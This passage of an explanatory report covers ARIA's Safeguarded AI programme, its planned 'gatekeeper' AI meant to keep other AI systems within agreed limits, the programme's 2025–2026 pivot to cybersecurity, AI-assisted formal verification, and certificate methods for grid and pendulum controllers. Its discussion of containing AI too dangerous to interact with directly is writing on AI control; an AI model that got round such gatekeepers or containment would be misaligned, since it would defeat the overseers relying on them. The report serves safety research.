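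Dickson objects that such applications would do little against the most serious risks. If nobody can guarantee that a drone will never harm anyone, a guarantee against losing control of advanced AI is even less likely. The reply also limits its goal here to containing AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly, and it excludes any that could discover and exploit new physical principles, since those could act in ways the world model leaves out.

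A verified grid controller would make the grid harder to attack or mismanage. But it would not restrict an unverified AI system that someone else runs, so the wider benefit depends on how many organisations adopt verification.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. In its original thesis, ARIA promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, with improvements in both performance and robustness.

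| Part of the programme | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling languages and proof tools | Support the gatekeeper | ARIA widened the scope and added funds |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Physical applications, first phase | £5.4 million for ten teams | Nine teams began work |
| Physical applications, second phase | £8.4 million | ARIA dropped it |
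| Cybersecurity | No separate funding | Eight projects share £22 million |

ARIA's call for proposals (2024) gives the planned sums for physical applications, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the first cancellation to general-purpose AI improving faster than expected, which made a dedicated team seem less valuable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a similar reason for dropping the second phase of physical applications. ARIA had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was much safer than open access to a chatbot, on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false.

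Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme instead aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications.

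Software is easier to start with because the code itself can serve as much of the model. AI has also made proofs take far less work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but thought modelling and specification were harder. Ammann likewise writes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

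### Results for physical systems

ARIA says it made the change for reasons of strategy and speed, so the change is only weak evidence that physical guarantees are infeasible. However, the programme will now fund fewer attempts to obtain them. As of December 2026, ARIA's programme page reports no physical system with a proved safety property and measured performance.

The page highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising applications. The team is now working with companies to build and test tools, but the page reports no measured savings or proved limits on shortages.

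Another ARIA-funded project concerns the electricity grid, one of the domains that *In response to critiques* recommends. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes methods for coordinating large numbers of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, and for stabilising the grid by adjusting the power that AI data centres use. The project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn together. According to the project's description, grid operators don't adopt this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. One of the project's aims was to add a gatekeeper, but the outputs it lists are control methods, not certificates.

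Power grid operators choose among a vast number of discrete actions, such as which lines to connect. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) says that this and the serious consequences of any violation help make existing methods with theoretical guarantees hard to apply directly.

Researchers have made more progress on small mathematical models of physical systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a method for training neural networks to act as certificates for systems with random disturbances, such as an inverted pendulum that a controller must keep upright. The conditions on a certificate hold throughout the model's state space, not just at sampled points. The method found certificates for some three- to five-dimensional models on which an earlier method had failed. It does not yet scale beyond five dimensions,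 and a realistic grid model can have thousands of variables.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) considers a regulator who receives a finished AI controller from a vendor. It looks for a forward-invariant set, which is a region that serves as an inductive invariant for the physical system. The region must contain no forbidden states. The range from 2 to 8 °C is such a region for the cold-room thermostat. The regulator would still have to confirm that the real machine starts inside the region and that its physical behaviour matches the equations in the proof.
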